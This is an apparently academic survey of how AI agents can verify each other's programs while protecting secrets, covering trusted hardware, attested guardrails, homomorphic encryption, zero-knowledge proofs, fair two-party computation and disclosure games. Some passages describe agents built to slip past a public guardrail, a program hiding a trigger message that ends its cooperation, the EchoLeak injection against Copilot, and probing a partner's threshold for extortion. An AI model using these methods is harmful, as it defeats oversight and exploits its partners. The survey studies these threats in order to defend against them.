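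Every message to another agent or an outside tool must pass through the platform, which checks it against the policy and records it in a log that reveals any tampering. In one example, the policy allows a coordinating agent to fetch data from one market service and delegate work to one analyst agent, and the platform blocks anything else.

Omega's policy only has to detect a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, not predict what the agent will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But a policy that blocks actions can't make an agent do what it has promised to do. It could stop A from contacting B's rivals, but it couldn't make A deliver the goods it had sold to B. Bodea and colleagues assume that each component keeps behaving according to its measurement after it passes validation, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels.

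### What an attested guardrail leaves open

Jin and colleagues built a simpler system with the same approach. Their guardrail is public software that screens an agent's messages, for example for unsafe content. Users of an online agent can't tell whether the developer runs the guardrail it advertises, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent. The researchers put the guardrail in a TEE, inside a program that handles everything the agent sends and receives. The measurement covers this program and the guardrail, but not the secret agent, which is loaded later. Each response comes with an attestation that includes a hash of the user's message and the response.

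The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. Guardrail checks and responses took about 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and creating an attestation added a tenth of a second. The machine with a TEE cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the TEE needs much more memory.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating a passed check as proof that the agent is safe. In their tests, the guardrail for unsafe content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. Because the measurement doesn't cover the agent, the agent might also use a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail entirely. To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of written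 instructions, with no code of their own.

Their prototype had another gap, because the agent's language model and the content guardrail's model both ran on outside services. The attestation therefore covered the code that sent each request but not the model that processed it. The researchers leave it to users to decide whether to trust those services. B would have the same problem if A's approved program used an outside model to choose its actions, because B could then infer little about A's decisions from the verdict.

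### Proofs that a committed model produced an output

A could also link its actions to the approved model without trusted hardware. It would publish a commitment to the model's weights, and the verdict would refer to that commitment. A would then attach to each message a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the message from a given input. Allen and colleagues explain that checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. Producing the proof is difficult, however. Jin and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's properties as prohibitive and TEEs as the efficient alternative.

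A's commitment has to cover its instructions to the model as well as the model's weights. Otherwise, A could secretly instruct the approved model to betray B, and the proof would still be valid. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so A could run the model 100 times and send the response it liked best. To prevent this, both agents could contribute to the random numbers the model uses, with each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's.

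### A machine that both agents build

A proposal called secure joint construction makes the agents' own code less important. The agents negotiate a program and build a machine to run it, with both watching the construction. They then hand over their resources to the machine, which acts for both of them.

A simple model shows why neither agent would hold back its resources. Each agent names a program, and a trusted service builds one machine for each different program named. Each agent then chooses whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which would then make the agent's move. Suppose both name a program that cooperates if both agents have transferred their resources and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only B transfers, the machine defects for B, and A gets at most 1.

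B needs to know the machine's program but not A's, so A's capitulation threshold can stay secret. But the model assumes that the builder is honest and that an agent transfers either everything or nothing. A real agent could hide some of its resources and use them to build a second agent that works against the machine. A and B would also have to state their goals to agree on how the machine should weigh them.

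Deposits can give agents limited assurance that a deal will be kept. Each agent could deposit money with a program that neither controls, such as a smart contract, which runs on a blockchain. The program would return A's deposit only if A kept the deal. If the deposit is larger than anything A could gain by cheating, B doesn't need to know how A makes decisions. But the program must be able to check whether A kept the deal, and Allen and colleagues point out that a system can confirm which website its data came from but not whether the data is true.

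### What can change after the check

Even if A runs the approved program, the agent may change later. An update to the program changes its hash, so B can notice it and ask for a new check. But many AI agents store what they have learned and consult it later, so their decisions can change while the program's hash stays the same. Omega encrypts this memory and numbers its entries, so the host can't secretly alter them or restore an old version. The agent can still change its behavior because of something it recorded itself.

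New inputs can have the same effect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user or any change to Copilot's code. A could similarly submit a program that cooperates until its owner sends a certain message. A validator that tried only ordinary messages would pass it. To rule this out, B needs a proof or a conservative analysis that covers every possible message, or an environment that accepts no messages after the check.

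Forough and colleagues explain that sealing one component doesn't protect the tools, stored data and other agents it relies on. If A delegates part of a task to a third agent, which delegates to a fourth, B needs recent evidence about all three. The researchers list attestation across such chains as an open problem and found no established framework that protects a system of agents from end to end.

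B can be most confident about a single decision when every input is fixed in advance and the sealed environment carries out the decision immediately. A longer relationship requires repeated checks, and each new verdict can reveal a little more about A.

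## What can a dishonest party still learn or gain?

A dishonest agent can learn from the verdicts, quit once it has its own answer, or draw conclusions when the other agent refuses to take part. It can do these things even if no one breaches the sealed processor or breaks the encryption, and each agent runs the program it submitted.

### Finding a threshold with yes-or-no answers

Suppose A's capitulation threshold is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. If B can choose the validator, B can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. B first tests whether the threshold is above 500,000. If it isn't, 500,000 candidates remain, and B next tests whether it is above 250,000. Ten answers leave fewer than 1,000 candidates, and twenty leave only one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With the three-way reports from the safe described earlier, B can divide the range into thirds and needs only 13 reports,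 because 3¹³ is 1,594,323.

B rarely needs to know exactly how large a threat A would give in to. Suppose B could prepare a threat of 1,000 units for £40 and extort £100 if A gave in, and thinks there is a 30% chance that A would. The threat would bring in £30 on average and cost £40, so B doesn't make it. But if B can use a validator to learn whether A would give in to 1,000 units, B can make the threat only when the answer is yes. B then has a 30% chance of making £60, or £18 on average.

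The last ten binary digits of A's threshold contain more information than that single bit, but they leave about 1,000 candidates spread across the whole range, so B would still put the chance at about 30% and make no threat.

After q yes-or-no answers, B's chance of guessing a secret is at most 2^q times what it was before, so three answers barely weaken a 128-bit encryption key. But this limit doesn't protect a threshold, because a rough idea of its size is enough for extortion.

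### Limiting what verdicts reveal

One remedy is to have every partner run the same deterministic validator on the same code, so that repeat runs reveal nothing new. Instead of repeating the check, A could even get one signed verdict and show it to everyone.

A validator that takes input from B isn't fixed in this sense. In the private test of a named price, a dishonest buyer can always enter "accept" and so learn the seller's answer. If the reserve price is a whole number of pounds up to £10,000, 14 tests are enough to find it. The seller can discourage this by making the sale binding whenever both sides accept, so that a buyer who tests £5,000 may have to pay it.

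If partners need different tests, A can limit how many questions it will answer about a secret. With fully homomorphic encryption, A can keep count because B needs A to decrypt each result. A sealed environment has to keep the count itself. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) gives the example of a hospital that stores a database on a cloud server, where a program answers queries until they use up a privacy budget. The paper proves that a secure processor can enforce such a limit if it remembers earlier runs, but not if it has no memory of them, because the server could keep restarting the program from the beginning. The host could also start a second environment with a fresh count, so A should send its code to only one.

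A's limit on questions must cover all its partners together. Otherwise, twenty partners could each ask for a different binary digit of the threshold and combine the answers, or B could pose as all twenty. But if A allows only three questions in total, it can deal with only three partners who want their own tests, and a hostile agent could use up all three questions on purpose. The count must also carry over when A updates its program but keeps the same threshold.

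Random noise makes each answer less informative. Suppose the environment reports the true verdict with probability 3/4 and the opposite otherwise. Each answer then gives B at most 0.19 bits of information, so B needs at least about 100 questions to find the threshold. The environment must give the same answer whenever B repeats a question. Otherwise, B could ask it 21 times and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 99% of the time.

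Noise also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs cooperate after a yes and defect after a no. If each verdict is right with probability p, each agent earns 1 + p on average. An agent that switches to a program that always defects earns 3 − 2p on average, because its partner sometimes receives a false yes and cooperates. Cooperation is therefore stable only if p is at least 2/3. At p = 3/4, keeping the original program earns 1.75 and switching earns 1.5.

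### Timing, failures and evidence of a check

A validator's running time can leak information beyond its verdict. If B can distinguish 1,000 finishing times, each run may leak up to 10 extra bits. Pass and colleagues note that Intel's SGX doesn't defend against an attacker who measures timing. The fixed release time in the sealed exchange hides the running time from a remote agent, but not from a host that can watch the machine.

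A failed run can also carry a message, as in the token exchange. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a version of the safe that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent has refused to disclose. But the original agents can see the deletion, so a copy could trigger it on purpose to signal one bit. A should therefore count failed runs against its budget.

A can also reveal information about its threshold by choosing when to quit. If A agrees to a test at 10,000 units but quits one at 1,000, B may guess that the threshold is the reason. To avoid this, A needs a rule for accepting tests that doesn't depend on its threshold.

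B may also want to prove to others that A took part, and Pass and colleagues show that an attestation can serve as evidence. If B has no secure processor, a valid attestation from the session must have come from somebody who has one. If both agents have one and the attestation doesn't identify the chip, A can deny taking part, because B could have produced the attestation alone. A can't use this defense with AMD's reports, because each chip signs with its own key.

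### Quitting after learning the result

Two agents, A and B, might toss a coin to decide which of them gets a contract. B commits to a random bit, A announces another, and B opens its commitment. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. B knows the result before opening, so if it wants a 1 and the result is 0, it can claim that its connection failed instead of opening the commitment. If A then tosses a coin of its own, the final result is 1 three times in four.

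Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol can remove this advantage entirely. Let r be the number of rounds, where each party sends one message per round, and suppose that honest parties agree on the result with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one party can cheat so that the other's result is 0 or 1 with a probability that differs from 1/2 by at least

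ε / (4r + 1)

If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2. A ten-round protocol then allows a shift of at least 1.2 percentage points.

Cleve's proof uses the result each party would announce if the other quit at a given point. Before any messages are sent, these fallback results are independent, so they agree only by chance. By the end they usually agree, so at some point one party's fallback must improve before the other's does. That party can look at its own fallback and then quit either at once or after one more message, whichever is more likely to leave the other party with the result the cheater wants. Cleve averages over 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that at least one reaches the bound. The cheater behaves honestly until it quits, so stronger encryption doesn't help.

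Longer protocols can reduce a dishonest party's advantage. Cleve describes one that takes the majority of r separate coin tosses, which limits the bias a cheater can introduce to an amount proportional to 1/√r.

### Functions that both sides can learn fairly

Cleve's result rules out fairness for XOR, which tells the parties whether their two bits differ. If they could compute XOR fairly, they could toss a fair coin by entering random bits. But *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions fairly. Cryptographers had assumed for two decades that this was impossible.

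One of their protocols tells A and B whether A's number is larger than B's, where both are whole numbers from 1 to m:

1. A and B run an ordinary secure computation that gives each of them a set of shares, which are meaningless on their own.
2. They exchange shares over m rounds, with B sending first in each round. A learns the answer in the round that matches A's number, and B in the round that matches B's number.
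3. If A quits in round k before B has an answer, B works one out as if A's number were k.

Suppose A has 3 and B has 5. In round 3, A learns that its number isn't larger. If A quits immediately, B compares 3 with 5 and gets the same answer. If A waits until round 4 to quit, B compares 4 with 5, which also gives that answer. If B's number had been 2, B would have learned the answer in round 2. If A quits in round 1, before it has learned anything, B acts as if A had entered 1, which A could have done anyway. A similar rule protects A if B quits.

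The number of rounds grows with the range of values being compared. At 50 milliseconds per round, comparing prices up to £10,000 takes just over 8 minutes, but comparing 32-bit numbers would take almost seven years. An AND gate needs only a fixed number of rounds, so the agents can test a single named price with complete fairness. If both validators are public, the agents could in principle combine their verdicts in the same way. Each would test its own code, prove in zero knowledge that it entered the true result, and learn only whether both had passed.

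This protocol covers every function over a small range of inputs that has no "embedded XOR", which is a pair of possible inputs for each party on which the function acts like XOR. An equality test has one, so the protocol can't make Tennenholtz's comparison of programs fair. If each secret is a single bit, a fair equality test is impossible, because its answer is the opposite of XOR. Gordon and colleagues give another protocol that handles some functions with an embedded XOR. *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Asharov, 2014) studies which functions allow complete fairness.

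Agents could also settle for a weaker guarantee. Gordon and Katz (2008) define one in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* and prove that even this is impossible for some functions with enormous numbers of both inputs and outputs. The result doesn't apply to a one-bit verdict, which has only two possible outputs.

### Two secure processors with clocks

In the sealed exchange described earlier, a single host could deliver its own verdict and drop the other agent's. Pass and colleagues solve this by giving each agent a secure processor with a clock that its owner can't change:

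1. Each agent gives its input to its own processor. The processors exchange the inputs over an encrypted channel, and both compute the result.
2. Neither processor releases the result yet. Each sets a very distant release time.
3. The processors take turns sending acknowledgments. Whenever a processor receives one, it halves its own waiting time.

Suppose both processors are initially set to release the result after 1,024 minutes. B lets the exchange run until its own processor's delay is down to 16 minutes, then cuts the connection. A's processor, which B can't switch off, will still release the result after 32 minutes. In general, if a cheater learns the result by round r, the honest agent learns it by round 2r.

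This protocol works for any function. Secure processors can't guarantee fairness in general without trusted clocks. Pass and colleagues prove that one processor with a clock isn't enough either, because the agent without a processor can pretend that any waiting period has already passed and finish its calculation at once.

One such processor does make a fair coin toss possible. A's processor tosses the coin, sends the encrypted result to B in round 3, and shows it to A only in round 4. If nothing reaches B in round 3, B tosses its own coin. A can block the message, but only before seeing the result.

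With two processors, each agent holds a machine that contains the other's secret, so this form of fairness increases the damage a hardware breach could do.

### When silence reads as bad news

An agent that refuses to be checked releases no verdict, but its refusal may still reveal something about it, through the unraveling mentioned at the start. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of agent, which keep 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their deals. Partners pay £1 for each percentage point of reliability they expect. If nobody proves anything, every agent gets £60. The 100% and 80% agents can earn more by proving their reliability, and once they have, the silent agents average 40%. The 60% agents then gain from proof, which lowers the silent average to 30%, so the 40% agents follow. Only the 20% agents stay silent, so partners can identify them by their silence.

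*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when proof costs money, complete unraveling is possible if and only if disclosure is always worth its cost when partners treat silence as the worst possible news. At a cost of £25, the 40% agents would keep £15 after proving their reliability. They would get £20 by staying silent, even if partners took them for 20% agents, so unraveling is incomplete. At £15, the outcome depends on what partners expect, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If partners assume that every silent agent is a 20% agent, the 40% agents pay for proof, because they keep £25 instead of getting £20. If partners expect the 40% agents to stay silent too, silence earns £30 and they don't pay.

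Partners must also know that a silent agent could have been checked. Suppose half the agents of each kind run on hardware that can't produce an attestation. The 40% and 20% agents that could be checked can then stay silent and pass for agents that can't be, and silence is worth about £51.

Some agents must also benefit from distinguishing themselves from those that stay silent. A buyer willing to pay £110 gains nothing by proving it, because the seller would ask for £110. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broad class of games in which one party discloses evidence and the other then acts. It finds that voluntary disclosure can produce, in equilibrium, almost any payoffs that some way of releasing the information could achieve, so full disclosure is only one of many possible outcomes. Zhang (2022) identifies conditions under which a party that can withhold evidence does as well as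 one that commits to a disclosure policy in advance.

An agent can also choose which verdicts to show. If an unreliable program has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent validators, it will pass at least one 88% of the time, and A could show only that pass. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one test but can secretly run more. The sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test, provided that the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run and that the sender could gain by choosing which results to show. An honest A would therefore benefit from an environment that reports how many times A has been tested.

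If enforced deletion makes inspection safer, honest agents have fewer reasons to refuse it, so partners can infer more from a refusal. *Conditional Recall* points out that the standard results on unraveling assume that a disclosure can't be taken back, and suggests that enforcing deletion afterwards could change what agents choose to reveal.

### Disclosure on agreed conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure lets an agent reveal its secret to some agents and withhold it from others, depending on what the others commit to do. In their model, each player has private information, called its type, and all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Each player submits a commitment device, which takes the other devices as input and determines the player's action and who learns its type. A player can withhold its type but can't fake it. The players also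 share a trusted source of random numbers so that they can coordinate their choices.

The theorem says that these games can produce any average payoffs that meet two conditions:

- Some joint plan of action, which may depend on everyone's types, produces them.
- Whatever its type, each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without telling it their types.

In the equilibrium that proves this, all players submit matching devices, disclose their types to one another and follow the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others still share their types among themselves but hide them from that player and punish it. This secrecy protects the honest players and makes the punishment effective.

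An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that can't disclose types, so it had to exclude any plan under which a player could gain by lying about its type. Verified disclosure removes that restriction. This matters in bargaining, where Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that private information can make it impossible to guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens.

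These devices recognize only exact matches, as Tennenholtz's program does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that judges the other programs by what they disclose and do. Like the simulating program described earlier, it acts unconditionally with a small probability ε, either by cooperating or by disclosing its type. If u is the highest possible payoff, an opponent can gain at most

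u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by deviating. With ε at 1% and a highest payoff of 3, this is about 0.06. The risk to a permanent secret is larger. An opponent that could repeat the encounter 100 times would have about a 63% chance of seeing the secret at least once.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an ideal that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can meet. The theorem also doesn't predict which of the many possible equilibria agents will reach.

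### Can an agent afford to decline?

Whether A can refuse depends on what B wants to test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, refusing a test of cooperation reduces A's payoff by at most 1, which happens when B responds by defecting and both would otherwise have cooperated. A should accept if it expects to lose less than that from the verdict and any leaked information. If most reliable agents accept such tests, refusing may also damage A's reputation with others.

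A test of A's threshold is harder to refuse safely, because tests that are credible and easy to run could set off the same unraveling among thresholds. A can say that it refuses all threshold tests on principle, but an agent with a low threshold would say the same.

The agents could agree to use only an environment whose public code rejects threshold tests. Nobody could then prove a high threshold there, so failing to prove one would reveal nothing. An agent with a very high threshold might still prove it elsewhere, but it would also have to show that the tested program is the one that will face the threat. Otherwise, anyone could submit a program that never gives in.

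## How do the designs compare in trust, cost and damage when they fail?

To compare the designs on one task, suppose that agents A and B have agreed on a test and must choose how to run it. A's program is 10,000 bytes long, or a few hundred lines of source code. B's validator scans it for forbidden instructions and returns one bit. As a circuit, the validator has about 1,000 AND gates per byte, or 10 million in total.

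### One test, four designs

In a TEE, an ordinary processor finishes the scan in well under a second. Starting the sealed virtual machine takes about 18 seconds on the system that Bodea and colleagues built.

Sending data takes up most of the time when the agents use a garbled circuit. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026) counts 32 bytes for each AND gate and 16 bytes for each input bit of the agent that evaluates the circuit. If B garbles the validator and A evaluates it, the agents exchange about 321 megabytes, which takes 2.6 seconds at one gigabit per second. This protects only against semi-honest parties. Garbling 100 copies to detect cheating would raise the total to 32 gigabytes and the time to more than four minutes, although newer methods need less.

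With FHE, A sends its encrypted program and B runs the validator on it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrapping operation on an H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. It uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that, at the paper's settings, can pack 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext and refresh them all at once. If the validator could always process 32,768 gates together and bootstrapped after each batch, the bootstrapping would take about 6 seconds. If it had to process the gates one at a time, the bootstrapping would take more than two days. A scan that treats every part of the program alike is closer to the 6-second case, and an analysis in which each step depends on the previous one is closer to the two-day case.

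With a zero-knowledge proof, A runs the validator itself and proves the result. Fang and colleagues needed about 7 minutes to prove a taint analysis of a 12,800-line program, so a proof about a few hundred lines should take minutes at most.

| | TEE | FHE | Garbled circuit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must an agent trust? | The chip's maker, whoever holds the machine, and the code inside | Only its own computer and software | Only its own computer and software | Its own computer and software and, for some short proofs, whoever ran the setup |
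| What must be hard to break? | Hashes, signatures and key exchange | Noisy equations over lattices (regular grids of points) | A cipher and oblivious transfer | Hashes or problems on elliptic curves, depending on the scheme |
| Whose input stays hidden? | Both agents' | A's, and B's if the scheme has circuit privacy | Both agents' | A's |
| Can the validator stay secret? | Yes, if a public checker confines it | Yes, with circuit privacy | Yes, with a universal circuit | No |
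| How many messages? | A few for attestation, then the code and the verdict | Four with tokens | A small fixed number | Two: a commitment and a proof |
| Can an outsider check the result? | Yes, if the outsider trusts the chip's maker | No | No | Yes, if the proof needs no questions from B |

The last row matters if A wants to show one verdict to many partners. Allen and colleagues describe a "collaborative" proof for cases where no single agent knows all the secrets. Several parties each hold a share of the secret and together produce one zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can verify.

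Circuit privacy hides B's validator only from A. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program is still visible to the server that runs it. B therefore can't hand the work to a rented server without revealing the validator to that server.

### The cost of sealed hardware

Thijsman and colleagues also measured how much sealing slows ordinary programs. Their system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and puts each party's code in a separate sandbox, so that A's program can't read B's inside the shared virtual machine. The hardware protection added little overhead beyond that of the sandbox. The total overhead was negligible for programs that go through memory in order, but programs that jump around in memory took about twice as long. A validator that follows another program's branches jumps around a lot, so its overhead may be closer to that of the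 slower programs.

A TEE can slow input and output much more than computation. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports less than 5% overhead for programs that mainly compute or use memory. Memcached, a program that mostly answers network requests, lost more than 80% of its speed with one supporting library and at most 5% with another. A validator reads one program and sends one bit, so the slowdown matters little for a check, but it could matter for an agent that keeps trading inside a TEE.

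Three studies of language models on GPUs got quite different results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) tested Llama 2 models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a rented cloud machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested models of up to 397 billion parameters on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

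| Measured by | GPU | Loss of speed when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | B200 | 1% to 3% when tuned, 30% to 40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference between the protected and unprotected speeds by the protected speed, which is slower. The table divides it by the unprotected speed, so its percentages are lower.

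Asad and Grunseid trace much of the variation to software. Each command from the processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Their test program sent about 181 commands per step of text generation, and protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, a step took only 1.04 times as long. Training a model on eight GPUs still took 10% to 13% longer, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

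### The cost of encryption

Garbled circuits become slow when the validator is an ordinary program rather than a purpose-built circuit. Earlier systems garbled a whole processor to run any program. In *RV2GC*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one of these systems, ARM2GC, spent 71% to 93% of its time on work other than processing protected gates, much of it going through parts of the processor that the current instruction didn't use. Their replacement keeps a small circuit for each instruction and runs only the one it needs. On nine test programs, it was 13 to 4,043 times as fast as ARM2GC.

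In their system, the validator has to be public, and the order of its instructions can't depend on A's code. Both parties must also be semi-honest. Virtual Secure Platform, from 2021, ran a complete small processor under FHE, which kept the program secret as well as the data. It ran at roughly one clock cycle per second, while an ordinary processor runs billions.

*Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) explains that the number of messages stays constant but the amount of data grows with the length of the run, because the agents must garble a processor's gates again for every clock cycle. A validator with a billion AND gates requires 32 gigabytes of data, which takes about four minutes to send at one gigabit per second. A validator with a trillion AND gates would take about three days at the same speed.

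Secure computation can also work on secret shares instead of garbled gates. This sends less data, but *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) points out that each layer of multiplications has to wait for a reply over the network. With 10,000 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, two distant agents would spend more than eight minutes waiting for replies.

FHE also requires A to send B evaluation keys, which let B compute on the ciphertexts without decrypting them. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts these keys at 10 to 50 gigabytes for neural networks. Keys of that size would take between one and seven minutes to send before B could start.

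Special chips can speed up FHE. In February 2026, Intel demonstrated one, Heracles, and reported speeds up to about 5,000 times those of its server processors. GPUs are a better comparison, because agents can already rent them. Jayashankar and colleagues ran FHE on several NVIDIA GPUs and matched the speed of CraterLake, a research chip design. Two other designs, ARK and Cinnamon, were 2.3 and 4.4 times as fast as the GPUs. Such chips handle only ciphertexts, so an agent doesn't have to trust them with secrets, but a faulty or rigged chip could still return a wrong verdict.

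Some analyses can avoid FHE. *Detecting Vulnerabilities in Encrypted Software Code while Ensuring Code Privacy* (2025) turns a program's data flow and control flow into an encrypted index, which authorized people can search for known kinds of flaw. Searching an index takes far less computation than running a circuit. However, searchable encryption usually reveals which entries match and when a search is repeated, and B could learn a lot about A's program from these patterns.

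### Can a language model judge encrypted code?

A language model could in principle be the validator under FHE. B would keep its model unencrypted on its own machine, and A would send its code encrypted. Since the verdict is one bit, the model would only have to process the code and generate one word.

Two groups timed the reading step for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, used a single GPU, while You and colleagues also split the work among eight:

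| Measured by | Hardware | Time to read 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

An unprotected H100 should do this in about a hundredth of a second, so encryption multiplies the time by roughly 10,000. Forough and colleagues put the usual slowdown from FHE and secure computation at 100 to 10,000 times.

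But 128 tokens cover only about 500 characters of code. A's program is about 20 times as long, so even the fastest system in the table would need at least seven minutes. The real time would be longer, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and that part of the work grows with the square of the length.

The model would also have to answer without reasoning first. In the SPARC tests, the models reasoned step by step before predicting what a program would do, and each token of reasoning requires another pass through the model. Allen and colleagues cite PUMA, a secure computation system that takes about five minutes per token for a model of similar size. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take three and a half days.

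In these experiments, You et al. decrypted the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, rather than a verdict. If A received that list, it could learn something about B's validator. B would therefore have to reduce the list to one bit under encryption, convert the bit to a token and add circuit privacy.

Zero-knowledge proofs are further behind. Allen and colleagues report that proving takes about a minute for networks with 18 million parameters, less than 1/400 the size of Llama-3-8B. For now, an encrypted language model can give a quick assessment of a dozen lines of code, but an agent that wants a frontier model to assess a whole program has to rely on a TEE.

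### What each failure exposes

A broken TEE can expose A's code at once, without A noticing. Dörre (2025), in *On (not) Trusting Trusted Hardware*, notes that an attacker needs only one insecure TEE anywhere to forge attestations, so A's code may already have leaked by the time A stops accepting a flawed chip.

FHE usually fails more slowly. B can keep its copy of A's encrypted program indefinitely, and can decrypt it if someone finds a faster way to solve the underlying lattice problem in ten years, or if A chose parameters that were too small. The damage depends on how long the secret stays valuable. A reserve price is worthless after the sale, but a capitulation threshold is sensitive for as long as the agent uses it.

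Sealed hardware has a version of this problem. The exchange described earlier uses Diffie-Hellman to protect A's code on its way to the TEE, and a large quantum computer could break that protection. A host that had recorded the messages could then read them, even if the TEE had worked perfectly and erased everything. A can insist on a key exchange based on lattice problems, which should resist such a computer.

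Some zero-knowledge proofs and commitments hide an agent's source code even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. If someone later breaks the mathematics behind them, dishonest agents can forge new proofs, but the old records still don't reveal the code.

Programming errors do different damage in each design. If the software that checks zero-knowledge proofs omits a condition, A can pass with a bad program, but A's secrets stay safe. A bug in a TEE's software can reveal both programs. With FHE, a bug in B's validator produces a wrong verdict. If A chooses random numbers carelessly when generating its key, everything A has encrypted with that key can be exposed.

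### How shared results can reveal an FHE key

Even correctly written FHE software can leak the key if A shares decrypted results carelessly. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed this for CKKS, the scheme used for the language-model figures above. CKKS leaves noise in the answer as a small error, so the decrypted result contains information about the key.

The small example of threshold FHE shows why. The full key was 19, the ciphertext was (31, 92), and all arithmetic kept only the last three digits. Decryption gives 92 − 31 × 19 = −497, which becomes 503 in this arithmetic. If A rounds this to 500 and announces only "yes", B learns just the verdict, but if A announces 503, B can calculate 92 − 503, which becomes 589, and divide by 31 to get the key, 19.

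A can prevent this by adding enough fresh noise before releasing the result. Releasing only a rounded verdict can also work, but not always. In 2024, researchers extended the attack to schemes that round, using computations where the noise occasionally grows large enough to flip the answer. An agent that sees which answers are wrong learns something about the noise, and therefore about the key.

A malicious B can learn A's code more directly. B already holds an encrypted copy of A's private key for bootstrapping, so it can run a "validator" that ignores A's code and returns the token for "yes" if the first bit of the key is 1. A sees a valid token and returns it as usual. If the key has 630 bits, 630 such answers give B the whole key, which it can use to decrypt A's entire program. The limit of one bit per run therefore protects A's code only if A uses new keys for each run, which requires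 sending new evaluation keys each time.

### Combining the designs

B could run FHE inside a TEE. Encryption would keep A's code secret, and attestation would show which validator B ran. An attacker who broke the TEE would find only ciphertexts of A's code, but could fake the verdict or substitute another test. The TEE adds a few percent to the running time of a computation that is already thousands of times slower than normal. The earlier compromise, in which B secretly picks a test from a list that A has approved, would become practical because the TEE could confirm the choice without a cryptographic proof that takes weeks.

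*TRUST* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a decryption key between a TEE and the ordinary part of the same server, so an attacker who reads the TEE's memory gets only half of the key. This helps against outsiders, but if B owns the server, B already has the other half, and A is no safer than with a TEE alone.

Splitting the secrets between machines is safer. Suppose an Intel TEE and an AMD TEE, in different buildings, each hold one share of both programs and run the validator as a secure computation between them. With the independent 5% failure rates assumed earlier, this cuts the chance of a leak from 9.75% to 0.25%. The protocol must withstand malicious parties, because a broken TEE may deviate from it. The TEEs also have to exchange hundreds of megabytes for the 10-million-gate validator, which is easy between data centers.

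Dörre designed a hybrid in which a failure removes only part of the protection. Two parties train a decision tree, a simple kind of prediction model, on data that neither wants to reveal. If their TEEs are fully secure, nothing leaks. If an attacker can see which parts of memory a TEE uses, some information leaks, but never more than in Dörre's protocol without TEEs.

Every cryptographic design still assumes that an agent can trust its own computer. Dörre relaxes this assumption by having one machine record a computation and a second, possibly from a different maker, repeat it and check the outputs. The result is secure if either machine is honest, but the computation runs more slowly.

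### Matching the design to the meeting

For a low-stakes deal, a TEE in a neutral cloud is usually the best choice. It costs little more than ordinary computing, can run any validator and produces a verdict that others can check. However, a leak of A's permanent source code could harm A beyond that deal, so A should instead send a short program written for the occasion.

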